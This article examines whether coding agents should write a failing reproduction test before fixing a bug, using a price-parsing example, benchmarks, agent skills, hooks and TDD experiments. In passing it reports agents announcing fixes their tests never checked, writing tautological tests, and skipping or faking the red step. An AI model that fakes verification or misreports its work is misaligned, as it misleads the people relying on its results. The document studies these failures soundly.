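# Requiring a Failing Reproduction Test Before a Coding Agent Fixes a Bug

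## Bugs, symptoms, causes and the failing test

A coding agent is a language model that reads a project's files, runs commands and changes the code by itself. Some developers tell or force such agents to start on a bug report by writing a small test that fails because of the bug. The agent runs the test and sees it fail before changing the code. This workflow, reproduce-first for short, comes from test-driven development, in which programmers write the test for a piece of code before the code itself. Supporters hope it will stop agents from making an error message disappear without fixing the fault behind it. Critics doubt that the order makes a difference and point out that a test can fail, and later pass, while the fault remains.

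### What an agent does with a bug report

A language model alone only produces text. The program around it, the scaffold, sends it the bug report, some instructions and a list of tools, then runs whichever tool the model picks and sends back the output. *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (Cheng, Tufano and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case, Google's internal repair system Passerine. At every step the model writes down its reasoning and makes one tool call to search the code, view a file, edit a file, run particular tests or finish. The scaffold adds the call and its result to the history and prompts the model for the next step, up to a limit of 25 steps in the paper's experiments. The commercial agent Claude Code also reads files, runs commands and makes changes, and according to Anthropic's *Best practices* its user can watch, redirect it or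 walk away. The final output is a patch, a set of edits to the code.

A test is a short piece of code that runs part of the program on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. It fails if the result is wrong or if anything crashes along the way, and otherwise it passes. Developers keep their tests and rerun them after each change to catch anything the change broke.

### One bug and three patches

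A small program in the language Python is enough to show most of what can go wrong. It handles prices that arrive as text:

```python
def parse_price(text):
    try:
        return float(text)
    except ValueError:
        return None

def total(items):
    return sum(parse_price(item) for item in items)

def tax(item):
    return 0.20 * parse_price(item)
```

The function `parse_price` turns text into a number, or returns `None`, Python's value for "nothing", when it cannot. It cannot read "1,200" because of the comma. The function `total` then crashes when it tries to add `None` to a number, and `tax`, which calculates a 20% tax, crashes when it tries to multiply by `None`. Suppose a customer reports that the total crashes for a basket with one item at 1,200 and one at 50. The report does not mention the crash in `tax` because the customer never got that far.

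An agent might answer with any of these patches:

| Patch | Change | `total(["1,200", "50"])` | `tax("1,200")` |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | crashes | crashes |
| A | `total` skips every `None` | 50 | crashes |
| B | `total` strips commas before it calls `parse_price` | 1250 | crashes |
| C | `parse_price` strips commas | 1250 | 240 |

Patch A is arguably worse than the bug. The crash at least made the problem visible, whereas now the shop undercharges by 1,200 and no message appears. Patch B gets the total right, but `tax` still crashes on the same item, and so will any new function that uses `parse_price`. Patch C repairs both functions with one change. Text such as "free" still comes back as `None` and crashes them, but that is a separate problem because nobody has decided how the program should handle it.

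The root cause of a failure is the defect whose repair removes the reported failure and any others the defect causes. Here, the root cause is that `parse_price` cannot read a comma. A symptom patch removes the visible failure but leaves the defect, so A and B are both symptom patches. B is also a partial patch because it repairs one manifestation of the bug and leaves others. A repairs none, because it stops the crash but leaves the total wrong.

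### Tests that should fail

A reproduction test is a test that should fail because of the reported bug and pass once someone has fixed it. (Research papers often write "bug reproduction test", or BRT.) For the customer's report it could look like this:

```python
def test_total_with_comma():
    assert total(["1,200", "50"]) == 1250
```

The red step means running the new test on the unfixed code and seeing it fail. The name comes from the red bar that testing tools used to display when a test failed.

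Researchers who grade such tests have the reference fix, the repair that the project's developers eventually accepted, which a working programmer lacks. Suppose patch C is the reference fix. The test above fails on the old code and passes with C, so it is a fail-to-pass test. If its author had added wrongly and written 1260, the test would fail on the old code and also with C, so it would be a fail-to-fail test. The red step looks the same for both tests because they stop at the same crash inside `total`, before Python compares the result with the expected number.

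An agent fixing a bug has no reference fix to check its test against. It can only establish that the test fails on the buggy code and passes on its own fix. A test that meets this condition is a candidate test. A candidate test can still be wrong. For example, an agent that has settled on patch A could write a test that expects a total of 50. This test fails on the old code, because `total` crashes, and passes with patch A, but it would also fail on the correct fix.

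*Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2026) includes this restriction in its problem statement, where the test writer gets only the bug report and the old code. Its system, e-Otter++, partly works around the restriction by generating several patches as stand-ins for the missing fix and favouring tests that pass on them. These patches are often wrong, but whether a test passes on them still helps predict whether it will pass on the real fix.

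Cheng and colleagues measured how often candidate tests are also fail-to-pass by running Passerine, with the model Gemini 2.5 Pro, 20 times on each of 120 bugs from Google while withholding the developers' fixes. Among the runs that the agent chose to end and that had a candidate test, 44% to 53% had one that was also fail-to-pass, depending on the instructions. So the strongest check available to the agent gave little indication of whether its test agreed with the developers' fix. Newer models probably do better, but the limit on what the agent can check does not come from the model.

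### From advice to programmers to benchmarks for agents

The practice is much older than coding agents. In *Test Driven Development*, Beck (2002) advises programmers to respond to a defect report by first writing the smallest test that fails and that will pass once the defect is fixed. His example separates symptom from cause. The report describes a bizarre large negative number, and the programmer should learn from it to test for integer rollover, which happens when a number outgrows the space the computer has set aside for it. *Self Testing Code*, an entry on Martin Fowler's website, describes how teams that rely on automated tests usually write a test that exposes the bug before they fix it. They often write a series of tests that gradually narrows the scope. In the price program, a programmer would start with a test of `total` and end with a test of `parse_price`.

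Early agents adopted a loose form of the habit. The field's standard benchmark was SWE-bench, and later versions of it are still the standard. It contains 2,294 real bug reports and requests ("issues") from 12 Python projects, each with the developers' fix and tests. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, May 2024) presented a scaffold that solved 12.47% of these issues with GPT-4 Turbo, a record at the time. The first tip in its prompt was to always start by trying to replicate the bug, then fix it, then run the reproduction again. The agent usually wrote a throwaway script for this rather than a test. In the demonstration included in the prompt, the script printed 344 before the fix and 345 after it. The agent took the change as proof that the fix worked, then deleted the script.

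Later in 2024, two groups graded the test itself. *SWT-Bench* (Mündler, Müller and colleagues, 2024) uses the developers' patch to grade tests, whereas SWE-bench uses the developers' tests to grade a patch. It excludes 311 issues where the developers' patch did not run reliably, leaving 1,983. The system under evaluation sees the issue and the old code and writes tests. The benchmark runs these tests before and after applying the developers' patch, and counts a success if at least one test goes from failing to passing and none fails afterwards. Any error counts as a failure, including a syntax error in the test, so it is trivially easy to write a test that fails on the old code. Requiring tests to pass after the patch rules out those with syntax errors, because they would still fail.

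Ahmed, Hirzel and colleagues (2024), in *TDD-Bench Verified*, started from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 issues that human annotators had screened for vague descriptions and unfair tests. They removed another 51 and kept 449. Their score for a set of tests multiplies two factors:

$$\text{score} = \text{failToPass} \times \frac{\text{deleted lines run} + \text{added lines run}}{\text{deleted lines} + \text{added lines}}$$

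The first factor is 1 if the tests fail on the old code and pass on the reference fix, and 0 otherwise. The fraction measures whether the tests run the code that the developers repaired. Its numerator counts the lines that the reference fix deleted and the tests run on the old code, plus the lines that the fix added and the tests run on the new code. Patch C replaces one line of `parse_price` with another. The test of `total` shown above runs the old line before the fix and the new line after it, so it scores (1 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 1. The benchmark averages the scores over all issues and multiplies by 100.

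In 2024, the best system that Ahmed, Hirzel and colleagues tried, with GPT-4o, wrote fail-to-pass tests for only 23.6% of the 449 issues. e-Otter++ later reached 63% on the same benchmark. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report 68.17% for Claude Opus 5 on 619 newer tasks, which exclude those that test-writing agents consistently got right. They also object that both 2024 benchmarks check a test against a single correct patch, so they don't show whether the test would pass on other correct patches or fail on incorrect ones.

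### Advice, workflow steps and gates

People use "reproduce the bug first" to describe quite different arrangements for agents. The weakest is advice in the prompt, like the tip in SWE-agent, which the model may or may not follow. In one run that Yang and colleagues analyse, on a bug in the Python library requests, the model wrote that it first needed to replicate the behaviour, but it found and edited the faulty line before writing its reproduction script. The script ran without trouble and the patch passed the developers' tests, but the script was never run on the original code, where it should have failed. Firmer wording helps up to a point. Cheng and colleagues told their agent that it must write and run a reproduction test before writing the fix, and 79% of the runs that edited any file edited a test file first.

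A fixed workflow step leaves the model no such choice, because the scaffold carries it out every time. Agentless, an open-source repair system that Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues describe, follows a set order. It locates the suspicious code, generates many patches, generates reproduction tests, and uses these with the project's existing tests to pick a patch. Because Agentless generates the tests after the patches, it shows that a fixed reproduction step does not guarantee that the test comes before the fix.

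A gate is a check, enforced outside the model, that blocks the next step until a condition holds. Users can build one in Claude Code by attaching their own commands to fixed points in the agent's work, as Anthropic's *Hooks guide* explains. A command that runs before each edit can cancel the edit and send the model a reason. A developer could use this to block changes to the program until a new test has run and failed. A gate is preferable to a requirement that appears only in the prompt because, as *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out, such a requirement is addressed to the same model that might not follow it.

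Real systems mix these arrangements. For bug fixes, Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* advises asking for a failing test, confirming that it fails for the expected reason, committing it (storing it in the project's history), and only then asking for the fix. The recipe's hook prevents the agent from editing the test file, but the order of the steps depends on the user. At Google, an automatic reviewer takes the test out of the finished patch, runs it on the buggy code and rejects the patch if the test does not fail. This is also a gate, but it checks only the finished patch, so it also accepts a test written after the fix.

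If a study adds a prompt instruction to write a failing test before fixing the bug and finds little effect, the practice may be useless, or the agent may have ignored the instruction in many of the runs.

### Hidden tests as a stand-in for the root cause

Very few studies directly check whether a patch repairs the root cause, because an expert would have to judge each patch and most studies evaluate thousands. They use hidden tests instead, usually the ones the developers added with their own fix. The agent never sees these tests, and its patch counts as correct if it passes them.

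Hidden tests can be too weak. *Probe to Generate* (2026) gives the example of django-11276, an issue in SWE-bench Verified from the web framework Django. The developers' tests check only the output of one function that escapes special characters, so a patch can pass them all by correcting that output, even if it omits a necessary change in the later code that processes web addresses. *SWE-Proof* (2026) estimates how common such cases are. For every patch that had passed all the tests in SWE-bench Verified, an auditor tried to write a new test that the patch would fail and the reference fix would pass. The auditor succeeded for 26.8% of the patches. Ahmed, Hirzel and colleagues cite an older count, which found 31.1% of passing patches on SWE-bench suspicious because of weak tests. Neither figure is a rate of symptom patches, because a patch can also differ from the reference fix if it contains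 a new mistake, or perhaps if the developers made an arbitrary choice that the bug report never mentioned.

Developers' tests can also be too strict and reject correct patches. While assembling a new benchmark, *SWE-sweep* (2026) had to screen out bugs whose tests demanded the exact wording of an error message or called a helper function that existed only in the developers' fix. An equally good repair would have failed those tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) calls developers' tests a necessary but insufficient condition, meaning that every correct patch passes them and some incorrect ones do too, but the *SWE-sweep* cases show that correct patches can fail.

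Weak tests are the more serious problem for the dispute over reproduce-first. Suppose the developers of the price program wrote hidden tests that call only `total`. Patches B and C would both pass, and a benchmark would record two successes. Even a workflow that got agents to always write C instead of B would not change the score.

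## The case for reproducing the bug first

Supporters of reproducing the bug first argue mostly from how debugging works and only occasionally from benchmark scores. An agent that has only read the bug report and the code has to guess the cause. They say a reproduction lets the agent work from behavior it has observed instead of a guess.

### The argument, step by step

*The Reproduce-First Rule (and the Fix That Doesn't Fix)*, a blog post published under the name of an autonomous coding agent (Bob, 2026), describes what goes wrong when an agent guesses at a fix. The agent reads the report, spots a plausible cause, edits two lines, runs the project's tests and announces a fix. The tests pass, but they may have passed before the edit too, because none of them covers the bug. Bob calls this the dominant failure of autonomous bug-fixing but gives no count to support that claim. The reasoning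 still holds, because tests that missed the bug before the edit can't show that the edit removed it. According to the post, the most common reason for skipping the reproduction is that setting one up takes five minutes, while editing the code takes ten seconds.

Reproducing the failure lets the agent check its guess about the cause. Suppose an agent working on the price program suspects that the customer's basket also contained an item with no price. When it runs `total` on the two reported prices alone, the crash still happens, so the missing price isn't needed to explain it. The instructions in *opensymphony 1.3.3*, a program that runs agents unattended and follows a design by OpenAI, require this kind of check before any change to the code, "so the fix target is explicit". The agent must record a concrete sign of the bug, such as a command with its output or a screenshot.

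A failing run also helps locate the fault. When a Python program crashes, it prints a stack trace, a list of the function calls still in progress. For the price program, the list ends at `total`, with a message that Python cannot add a number and `None`. `parse_price` is not on the list because it has already finished. An agent that looks only at the crash will therefore tend to edit `total`, as patches A and B do. To write patch C, it has to find where the `None` came from. Wang, in *How We Hit 83.4% on SWE-bench Verified (Part 1)*, recommends recording a debug trace, which lists every call with its inputs and its result. Here it would show that `parse_price` received "1,200" and returned `None`.

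*Root Cause Tracing*, by the programmer Jesse Vincent (known online as Obra), describes a real case in which a test run created a Git repository, the store for a project's history, in the middle of the source code. The command that creates repositories had received an empty string instead of a folder name, so it used the current folder. Tracing the empty string back through five levels led to a test that read the name of its temporary folder before the setup code had filled it in. A check for empty strings next to the command would have prevented the stray repository, but the test would still have read the name too early. The actual fix raises an error whenever anything reads the name before it is set.

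The reproduction also tells the agent when to stop. Claude stops when the work looks done, Anthropic explains, and without a check that it can run, it has nothing else to go on. If the agent has a test that expects 1250 from `total`, patch A won't satisfy it, because the total is now 50. The agent needs to see the test fail before the fix because, as Willison points out in *Red/green TDD*, a test that already passes does nothing to confirm the new code. (Simon Willison is a programmer who writes about coding agents, and "red/green" means watching a test fail and then pass.)

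The test then stays in the project and guards against the bug's return. Elezea's *Agentic manual testing* (2026) quotes Willison, who tells an agent that finds a bug by trying out the program by hand to fix it with red/green TDD, so that the permanent tests cover the case.

A reproduction test helps the agent find the cause, because checking a guess against a real failure and tracing the bad value both narrow down where the defect is. If the test passes after the fix and keeps passing later, that shows only that the reported failure is gone and hasn't come back. Patch B removes the reported failure, but `tax` still crashes. Anthropic therefore overstates the case when it calls a test that existed before the fix, and that the agent couldn't rewrite, "proof the bug is gone".

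Diagnosing the bug requires only a failing run, which a throwaway script or a person clicking through the program can provide without a test. Guarding against the bug's return requires a saved test, but the agent could write it after the fix.

### How people write the rule down

Many users put the rule in a skill, a file of instructions that an agent loads when a task calls for it. One of the strictest is by Stainer, in *reproduce-first-debugging*. Its "Iron Rule" forbids any edit to the source code until a single command reproduces the failure and the agent has pasted the output, with the observed result next to the expected one. The rest of the procedure goes roughly like this:

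1. Record which of the project's tests already fail, so that new breakage can't hide among them.
2. State a possible cause in one sentence that an experiment could refute, then run the experiment. After three refuted causes, stop guessing and bisect, for example by repeatedly halving the project's history to find the change that introduced the bug.
3. Write a regression test, see it fail, make the smallest possible fix and see the test pass.
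4. Run the original command and the project's other tests again, then search the code for sibling bugs.

In the price program, the search at the end might well find `tax`. The skill also lists signs of a symptom patch: guards against `None`, catch-all error handlers, added waits or retries, and weakened tests. If a patch contains one of these, the agent has to report it as a "mitigation" instead of a fix, which is the right label for patch A. If the agent cannot reproduce the bug, it has to write "unverified" in its report. These rules are only advice to the model. Stainer lists a hook that would block edits until a reproduction note exists as future work.

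Vincent's own debugging skill is probably far more influential. It belongs to *Superpowers*, a collection that has about 271,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub and is listed in the official plugin marketplaces for Claude and for OpenAI's agent Codex. In a piece also titled *Superpowers*, Willison (2025) describes Vincent's process as encouraging red/green TDD, but the debugging skill starts with diagnosis. *Systematic Debugging* (Obra, 2026) forbids fixes until the agent has investigated the root cause. The agent reads the error messages in full, reproduces the bug, looks at recent changes and traces the bad value to its source. It compares the broken code with similar code that works, writes down one hypothesis and tests it with the smallest possible change. Only after these steps, the agent writes a failing test, which it must have before making the real fix. An agent that follows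 the skill exactly may therefore edit the code once, as an experiment, before the test exists.

The skill reports that the systematic approach fixes 95% of bugs on the first attempt, compared with 40% for "random fixes", and takes 15 to 30 minutes instead of two to three hours. It attributes these figures to "debugging sessions" but doesn't give the number of sessions or explain how they were compared, so the figures are weak evidence.

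The AI company Nous Research has adapted the skill for its agent Hermes and put much more weight on the reproduction. Its *Systematic Debugging* requires the agent to have a fast, repeatable command that fails on the user's exact symptom before it reads code to form a theory. A command that only checks for a crash isn't enough. In the price program, this rules out a test that calls `total` and ignores the answer, because patch A would pass it. Once the command fails reliably, the agent shrinks the example by removing one element at a time. Dropping the item at 50 makes no difference, but dropping the comma from "1,200" stops the crash, so the agent learns that the comma matters, a fact missing from the error message.

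Scaffold prompts can be much shorter. *mini-swe-agent*, a stripped-down successor to SWE-agent from the same group, has a core of only about 100 lines of Python and is used by companies including Meta and NVIDIA. The documentation of CooperBench, a benchmark for agents working alone or together, includes a sample prompt in the same style, ending with the submission command that appears in EvalScope's version of the mini-SWE-agent loop. Its workflow has five short lines: analyse the codebase, reproduce the issue, fix it, verify the fix, and submit. The prompt contains no instruction to write a test, no definition of a successful reproduction, and no instructions for a bug that the agent cannot reproduce.

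OpenAI's advice for Codex is only a little more demanding. The example in *Workflows* is a settings page that shows "Saved" without saving anything. The user gives Codex the exact clicks that trigger the bug and asks it to reproduce the bug before proposing a patch. After patching, Codex should repeat the clicks and add a regression test "if feasible".

### Cursor's Debug Mode

Debug Mode, which the code editor Cursor introduced in December 2025, uses logging instead of a test. The user describes the bug, and the agent reads the code and writes down several hypotheses about the cause. To test them, it adds logging statements, which record values while the program runs. The agent has to form its hypotheses before the bug is reproduced because they determine what to record.

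Next, the user triggers the bug by hand while the agent collects the logs. According to Kozy and Slepak's *Introducing Debug Mode*, the agent can then pinpoint the cause and often needs to change only two or three lines. With the fix in place, the user repeats the steps that triggered the bug. If the bug is gone, the agent removes the logging; otherwise, it adds more and they repeat the process. The user can also reject a fix that works technically but doesn't feel right.

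In the price program, the logs would probably show `parse_price` returning `None` for "1,200", which points towards patch C. The final check is weaker, because a user who tries the same basket again would accept patch B just as readily. Kozy and Slepak write that the mode reliably fixes bugs that the best models could not fix alone, but they give no numbers. In its documentation, Cursor recommends the mode for problems such as timing bugs and memory leaks, but says that its ordinary agent mode is faster for simple errors with a clear stack trace. Even Cursor, then, does not require a reproduction for every bug.

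Cursor's *Finding and fixing bugs*, a general guide, calls for a reliable reproduction at the start and a regression test after the fix. The instructions for agents working on Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, have no reproduction step, but they require the agent to read every core file in full before editing.

| Guidance | Required before the fix | When the agent writes a lasting test |
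|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | a failing test | before the fix |
| Stainer | a command that reproduces the failure, a tested cause, a failing test | before the fix |
| Obra | a reproduction, a traced cause, a failing test | after the diagnosis, before the fix |
| OpenAI | a local reproduction | if feasible |
| Kozy and Slepak | a logged reproduction by the user | no such step |
| Cursor (general guide) | a reliable reproduction | after the fix |
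| Chromium | a full reading of the core files | after the change |

All of these except Chromium call for a reproduction, but they differ on the test. Bob treats reproduce-first and test-driven development as separate rules, because an existing test or a command that triggers the bug is enough to reproduce it.

### Is it the test or the diagnosis that helps?

The more elaborate skills add a lot of diagnosis around the test, and that diagnosis may account for most of their benefit. Wang's post gives some reason to think so, because it describes agents that reproduce the bug with a failing script and still patch only the symptom. They add a check for `None` at the line that crashed, so the script passes, but the function that supplied the `None` is still wrong.

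Wang tries to make the cause easier to find by letting the agent query the debug trace for a function's inputs or its caller. The reproduction also has to start from something a real user would do. If a script calls an inner function directly, the agent tends to blame that function, even though the bad input may have come from elsewhere. The system allows edits only after it has checked the reproduction against the bug report. The 83.4% in the post's title is the combined pass rate for the whole method, including later stages that generate and verify the fix, so it doesn't measure how much the reproduction contributed.

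Supporters can reply that a diagnosis is of little use if nobody can check it. A language model can produce a convincing explanation for almost any bug, and Cursor warns that agents sometimes make up plausible ones. Course slides from UT Austin describe it as a misunderstanding to think that an explanation becomes a diagnosis once it fits the observed failure. The explanation must also make a prediction that could turn out to be false. If the comma is the cause, for example, `total(["1200", "50"])` should return 1250, which the agent can check in a second. Nous Research's skill requires three to five ranked hypotheses, each with a prediction, and the agent must sharpen or discard any without one. To run such experiments, the agent needs a failure it can switch on and off, which the reproduction provides.

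This is a good argument for reproducing the bug, but a weaker one for writing the permanent test before diagnosing it. A test based only on the customer's report can check only for what the customer saw, which was a crash in `total`. A test that expects 1200 from `parse_price("1,200")` would fail on patch B and pass on patch C, but the agent can't think of that test until it knows where the fault is. That favours Vincent's order, in which the agent roughly reproduces the bug, then diagnoses it, then writes a failing test aimed at the cause.

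Vincent's order has its own risk, because the diagnosis may be wrong. Suppose the agent decides that text such as "free" causes the crash and writes a test that expects `parse_price("free")` to return 0. The test fails on the old code and passes after a small change, but the customer's basket still crashes. Stainer's procedure would catch this mistake, because the agent must rerun the original reproduction after the new test passes.

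## The case that the order of test and fix does not matter

The skills by Vincent and Stainer both require a failing test before the fix. Willison recommends this practice for agents' code in general and calls "use red/green TDD" a succinct way to get better results. Sceptics doubt that the order matters, for two reasons. They argue that writing the test first makes a person slow down and state what the code should do, but an agent may gain nothing from that. They also argue that a test shows the same thing about a finished patch no matter when the agent wrote it.

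The two reasons correspond to two uses of a test. A test used to guide the fix has to exist before the fix does, but a test used as evidence for whether to accept the fix can be written any time before that decision.

### What an agent gains from writing the test first

Before writing a test of `total`, a programmer has to decide what the right answer is. That is easy for "1,200" and "50", but an item marked "free" makes the programmer consider a case they might otherwise have missed. In *TDD inside the agent loop* (2026), an article on Martin Fowler's website, Birgitta Böckeler of the software consultancy Thoughtworks describes this as friction that makes people think about how the code should behave before they know how to build it. She argues that an agent doesn't experience this friction because it can write a test in the same instant as it plans the implementation.

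For example, an agent that has settled on patch A will write a test that expects 50. The test then appears before the fix in the project's history, even though the agent chose the fix first.

Some of the other benefits even more clearly apply only to human programmers. Beck's main reason for test-driven development was to manage fear. He argued that hard problems make programmers tentative, and each passing test lets them relax because that much progress is safe. An agent working alone doesn't need this reassurance, and Böckeler doesn't get the same confidence from tests she didn't write step by step herself.

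Agents may also be poorly prepared for test-driven development. Ivett Ördög, whom Böckeler quotes, suspects that language models learned mostly from finished functions and their descriptions, and saw very few examples of someone building a function test by test. Few programmers seem to work that way. *Studying Test-driven Development and its Retainment Over a Six-month Time Span* (Baldassarre, Caivano and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of 594 open-source projects in which only 16 developers used the method for more than a fifth of their changes. According to a post on marclove.pages.dev (2026), an agent told to use the method often ignores the instruction, or it writes the whole test file and the implementation together and runs the tests at the end. The post calls forcing traditional test-driven development on agents "performative".

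This objection applies only to agents that work unattended. Böckeler separates that case from two others, in which a person writes the tests or reviews each failing test before the agent continues. In those two cases a person does the thinking, and the review is useful only if the test comes first.

Some people dispute that the benefit depends on a person. *Agents Should Do TDD* (tddbuddy.pages.dev) argues that the cycle of writing a tiny test, writing the smallest code that passes it and cleaning up steers the search towards correct code whoever runs the cycle. A February 2026 summary of a Thoughtworks retreat, quoted in *Fragments* (2026), listed test-driven development as "the strongest form of prompt engineering". A plausible mechanism is that a language model's next step depends on the text it has been given so far, so a test that expects 1250 could influence the patch even if the model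 felt no friction while writing the test. Experiments would be needed to show whether this happens often enough to matter.

### The same evidence in either order

The argument about evidence doesn't depend on how agents think, and it applies equally to people. Suppose an agent writes patch C first and the test of `total` afterwards. It can put the old code back, run the test and see the crash, then restore the patch and see the test pass. Reproduce-first would have given the same two results. The red step is still necessary, but it can come after the fix. Google's automatic reviewer relies on this when it runs the test from a finished patch on the buggy code.

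A good objection to this is that an agent that has already written the fix can see what it returns and may copy that into the test as the expected result. Böckeler calls such a test tautological, because it comes from the same logic it is meant to check and so can't fail when that logic is wrong. Writing the test first should make this mistake less likely. But in her experiment, some agents that wrote their tests first still made it, in one case by rerunning the program's code to calculate the "expected" answer. Where the expected result comes from matters more than the order. If the agent gets 1250 by adding up the prices in the customer's report, the test is sound whether the agent writes it before or after the fix.

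Böckeler cares about having good regression tests and not about how the agent arrived at them, as long as she can measure how good they are. She measures them with mutation testing, in which a tool makes small deliberate errors in a program and checks whether the tests notice. Each altered copy of the program is a mutant, and a test that fails on a mutant "kills" it. Baldassarre and colleagues give the usual score:

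$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants killed}}{\text{all mutants}} \times 100$$

Suppose the price program with patch C has two mutants. In one, `parse_price` always returns `None`. In the other, `tax` divides by the price instead of multiplying. The test of `total` kills the first mutant because `total` crashes, but it misses the second because it never calls `tax`, so the score is 50. Adding a test that expects `tax("1,200")` to return 240 raises the score to 100.

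A high score shows that the tests would fail if the program's behaviour changed, but not that the behaviour is right. An agent that chose patch A and wrote a test expecting 50 could score well, since the test would fail on any mutant that moved the total away from 50. Mutation testing is therefore a good check on whether tests guard against future mistakes, but it can't replace a comparison with the bug report.

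### The Thoughtworks experiment

Böckeler ran a small experiment to test whether test-driven development makes a difference when an agent does it alone. With Claude's help, she wrote three programming tasks with deliberately odd rules, so that the model couldn't repeat a familiar solution. The small task was to validate codes for medical appointments, the medium one to turn raw records into a text report, and the large one to manage a shop's loyalty points. The model Sonnet 4.6 wrote all the programs and was always told that the tests should cover at least 80% of the code.

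She made one batch for the small task, three for the medium task and one for the large task. Each batch had two programs written with instructions for test-driven development and two written without them. One medium batch also included two "test-first" programs, for which the agent wrote the tests before the code but not one test at a time. A separate Sonnet agent read the transcripts to check how well each run had followed the method. A stronger model, Opus 4.8, then ranked the programs and their tests without knowing how the coding agent had produced them.

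| Batch | Opus's ranking, best first | Mutation scores without TDD | Mutation scores with TDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | no TDD, no TDD, TDD, TDD | 89.6, 92.3 | 93.6, 93.2 |
| Medium 1 | no TDD, no TDD, TDD, TDD | 84.2, 89.6 | 81.0, 77.3 |
| Medium 2 | no TDD, test-first, no TDD, TDD, test-first, TDD | not given | not given |
| Medium 3 | TDD, no TDD, no TDD, TDD | 89.6, 84.2 | 90.2, 81.1 |
| Large | no TDD, TDD, TDD, no TDD | 86.9, 89.4 | 85.6, 85.2 |

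The test-driven programs did slightly worse overall. A test-driven program ranked first only once, after Böckeler had strengthened the prompt's instructions on design and restructuring, and the other program written with that prompt came last. She saw no meaningful difference in the mutation scores, although the test-driven runs had far fewer tests. On the small task, they had 20 and 21 tests, compared with 58 and 61 for the other runs, and killed slightly more of the mutants. Having fewer tests could count in their favour, because a project has to maintain its tests, but Opus listed "fewer tests" as a weakness.

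Böckeler then told Opus which method each run had used and asked it to explain the ranking from the transcripts. According to Opus, the test-driven agents made one small decision at a time and rarely went back, so the first test tended to determine the program's structure, and any behaviour they forgot to test never got written. The other agents, including the test-first ones, had planned the whole design before writing anything. This explanation is reasonable, but it has little bearing on a repair like patch C, which changes one line of an existing design.

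The test-driven runs also used many more tokens (the small chunks of text that a language model reads and writes), with 8.5 times as many on the small task, 3 times on the medium one and 4.9 times on the large one. These totals exaggerate the difference in price because they count the whole history again at every step, and providers charge much less for text that the model has recently read. The two test-first runs used about 268,000 and 620,000 tokens, fewer than either run without TDD (about 703,000 and 770,000), so the extra tokens seem to come from working in many small steps rather than from writing tests before code. Reproduce-first usually requires one test before one fix, so the test-first runs are the closer comparison, though there were only two and they finished second and fifth out of six.

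None of the test-driven runs followed the method perfectly. Agents sometimes skipped or faked the red step, and sometimes wrote so much code for one test that the next passed immediately. Böckeler argues that even a genuine red step proves something only if someone checks why the test failed. If the same agent writes the test and reports the failure, the user learns that the test failed but not whether it failed for the right reason. The test that wrongly expects 1260 from `total`, for example, fails for the wrong reason. Her argument is a serious objection to any workflow that relies on an unchecked red step, but it doesn't favour either order, because a test written after the fix and run on the old code can also fail for the wrong reason.

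She concludes that the effort isn't worth it on present evidence. She has stopped telling her agents to write tests first and relies on mutation testing and other automatic feedback instead.

Böckeler warns that the sample is very small, and it is even smaller than the table suggests because she reused the same two non-TDD programs in all three medium batches. The experiment produced only 18 different programs. The reuse also shows roughly how consistent the judge was. Opus, which made up its own criteria each time, ranked the program with 75 tests above the one with 107 in the first medium batch and found no correctness bugs in it. In the next two batches it ranked the program with 107 tests higher, and in the last it reported that the 75-test program crashed on inputs such as infinity. Since the order of the same two programs changed between batches, a difference of one or two places between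 methods means very little.

The mutation scores are also inconclusive. In the large batch, the program with the highest score ranked last because it had two serious bugs, including one that let customers spend points dated in the future. One of the test-driven programs added employee counts to a dollar total, and one of its tests required the wrong total. The experiment showed no sign of a large benefit from test-driven development on small new programs, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

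### Studies of human programmers

Researchers were asking whether the order matters long before coding agents existed. In *A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process* (2016), Fucci, Erdogmus and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the order from the effects of the other habits that come with test-driven development. They ran week-long workshops at two companies, where 39 professionals worked on up to three programming tasks each: steering a vehicle on a grid, scoring a bowling game and extending a program that recommends concerts. A plug-in recorded their edits and test runs and divided the work into cycles, each ending when all the tests passed.

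From these records, the researchers calculated how often a cycle began with a test, how long cycles lasted, how much their length varied, and how many went into refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does. They measured quality by running their own checks on the features each person had attempted. With 82 observations, they fitted a statistical model and removed the factors that added too little to its predictions. What remained was:

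$$\text{quality} = 77.7 - 0.34L - 0.43V - 0.25R$$

Here quality is the average percentage of checks passed, $L$ is the median cycle length in minutes, $V$ is the typical deviation from that median in minutes, and $R$ is the percentage of cycles spent on refactoring. If the median cycle were ten minutes longer, predicted quality would be 3.4 points lower. The order of test and code was one of the factors they removed from the model. They suggest that when test-driven development helps, it does so because it gets people to work in short, steady steps.

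This is some evidence against a large effect of order, but the design could have hidden a smaller one. Everyone did the third and hardest task in the sessions on test-driven development, and the model does not control for task. On average, only a third of the cycles began with a test, so there was little consistent test-first work. The plug-in also counted a cycle as test-first when someone wrote a test and then code that passed it, even if they had never seen the test fail, so the study measured the order of writing but not whether the test failed first. Fucci and colleagues add that writing tests first may help when the requirements are unclear, which they weren't in these tasks.

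A much larger project, *A Family of Experiments on Test-Driven Development* (Santos, Vegas and colleagues, 2020), reached a similar result. It combined 12 experiments, with 411 participants in total, at eight universities and four companies. The experiments compared test-driven development with working in the same short cycles but writing each test after the code. Programs written test-first scored about 7 percentage points lower on the researchers' tests. The 95% confidence interval ran from 14.5 points worse to 0.3 points better, so the difference was not quite statistically significant. All the participants were new to test-driven development and had two and a half hours for each toy task. People with years of practice might do better. Santos and colleagues also point out that many earlier studies with favourable results had compared test-driven development with writing the whole program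 first and testing it at the end, so the short cycles could have produced the benefit.

Baldassarre and colleagues followed 30 students for about six months as the students alternated between test-driven development and whatever approach each preferred. Test-driven development changed neither the quality of the programs nor the students' productivity, but the students wrote more tests with it, and those tests detected a larger share of the mutants. Böckeler's agents, by contrast, wrote fewer tests when they followed the method. Better tests would be an advantage for anyone who wants them as evidence. However, some students may have written few or no tests when using their preferred approach, so we can't tell from the student study whether the order was responsible.

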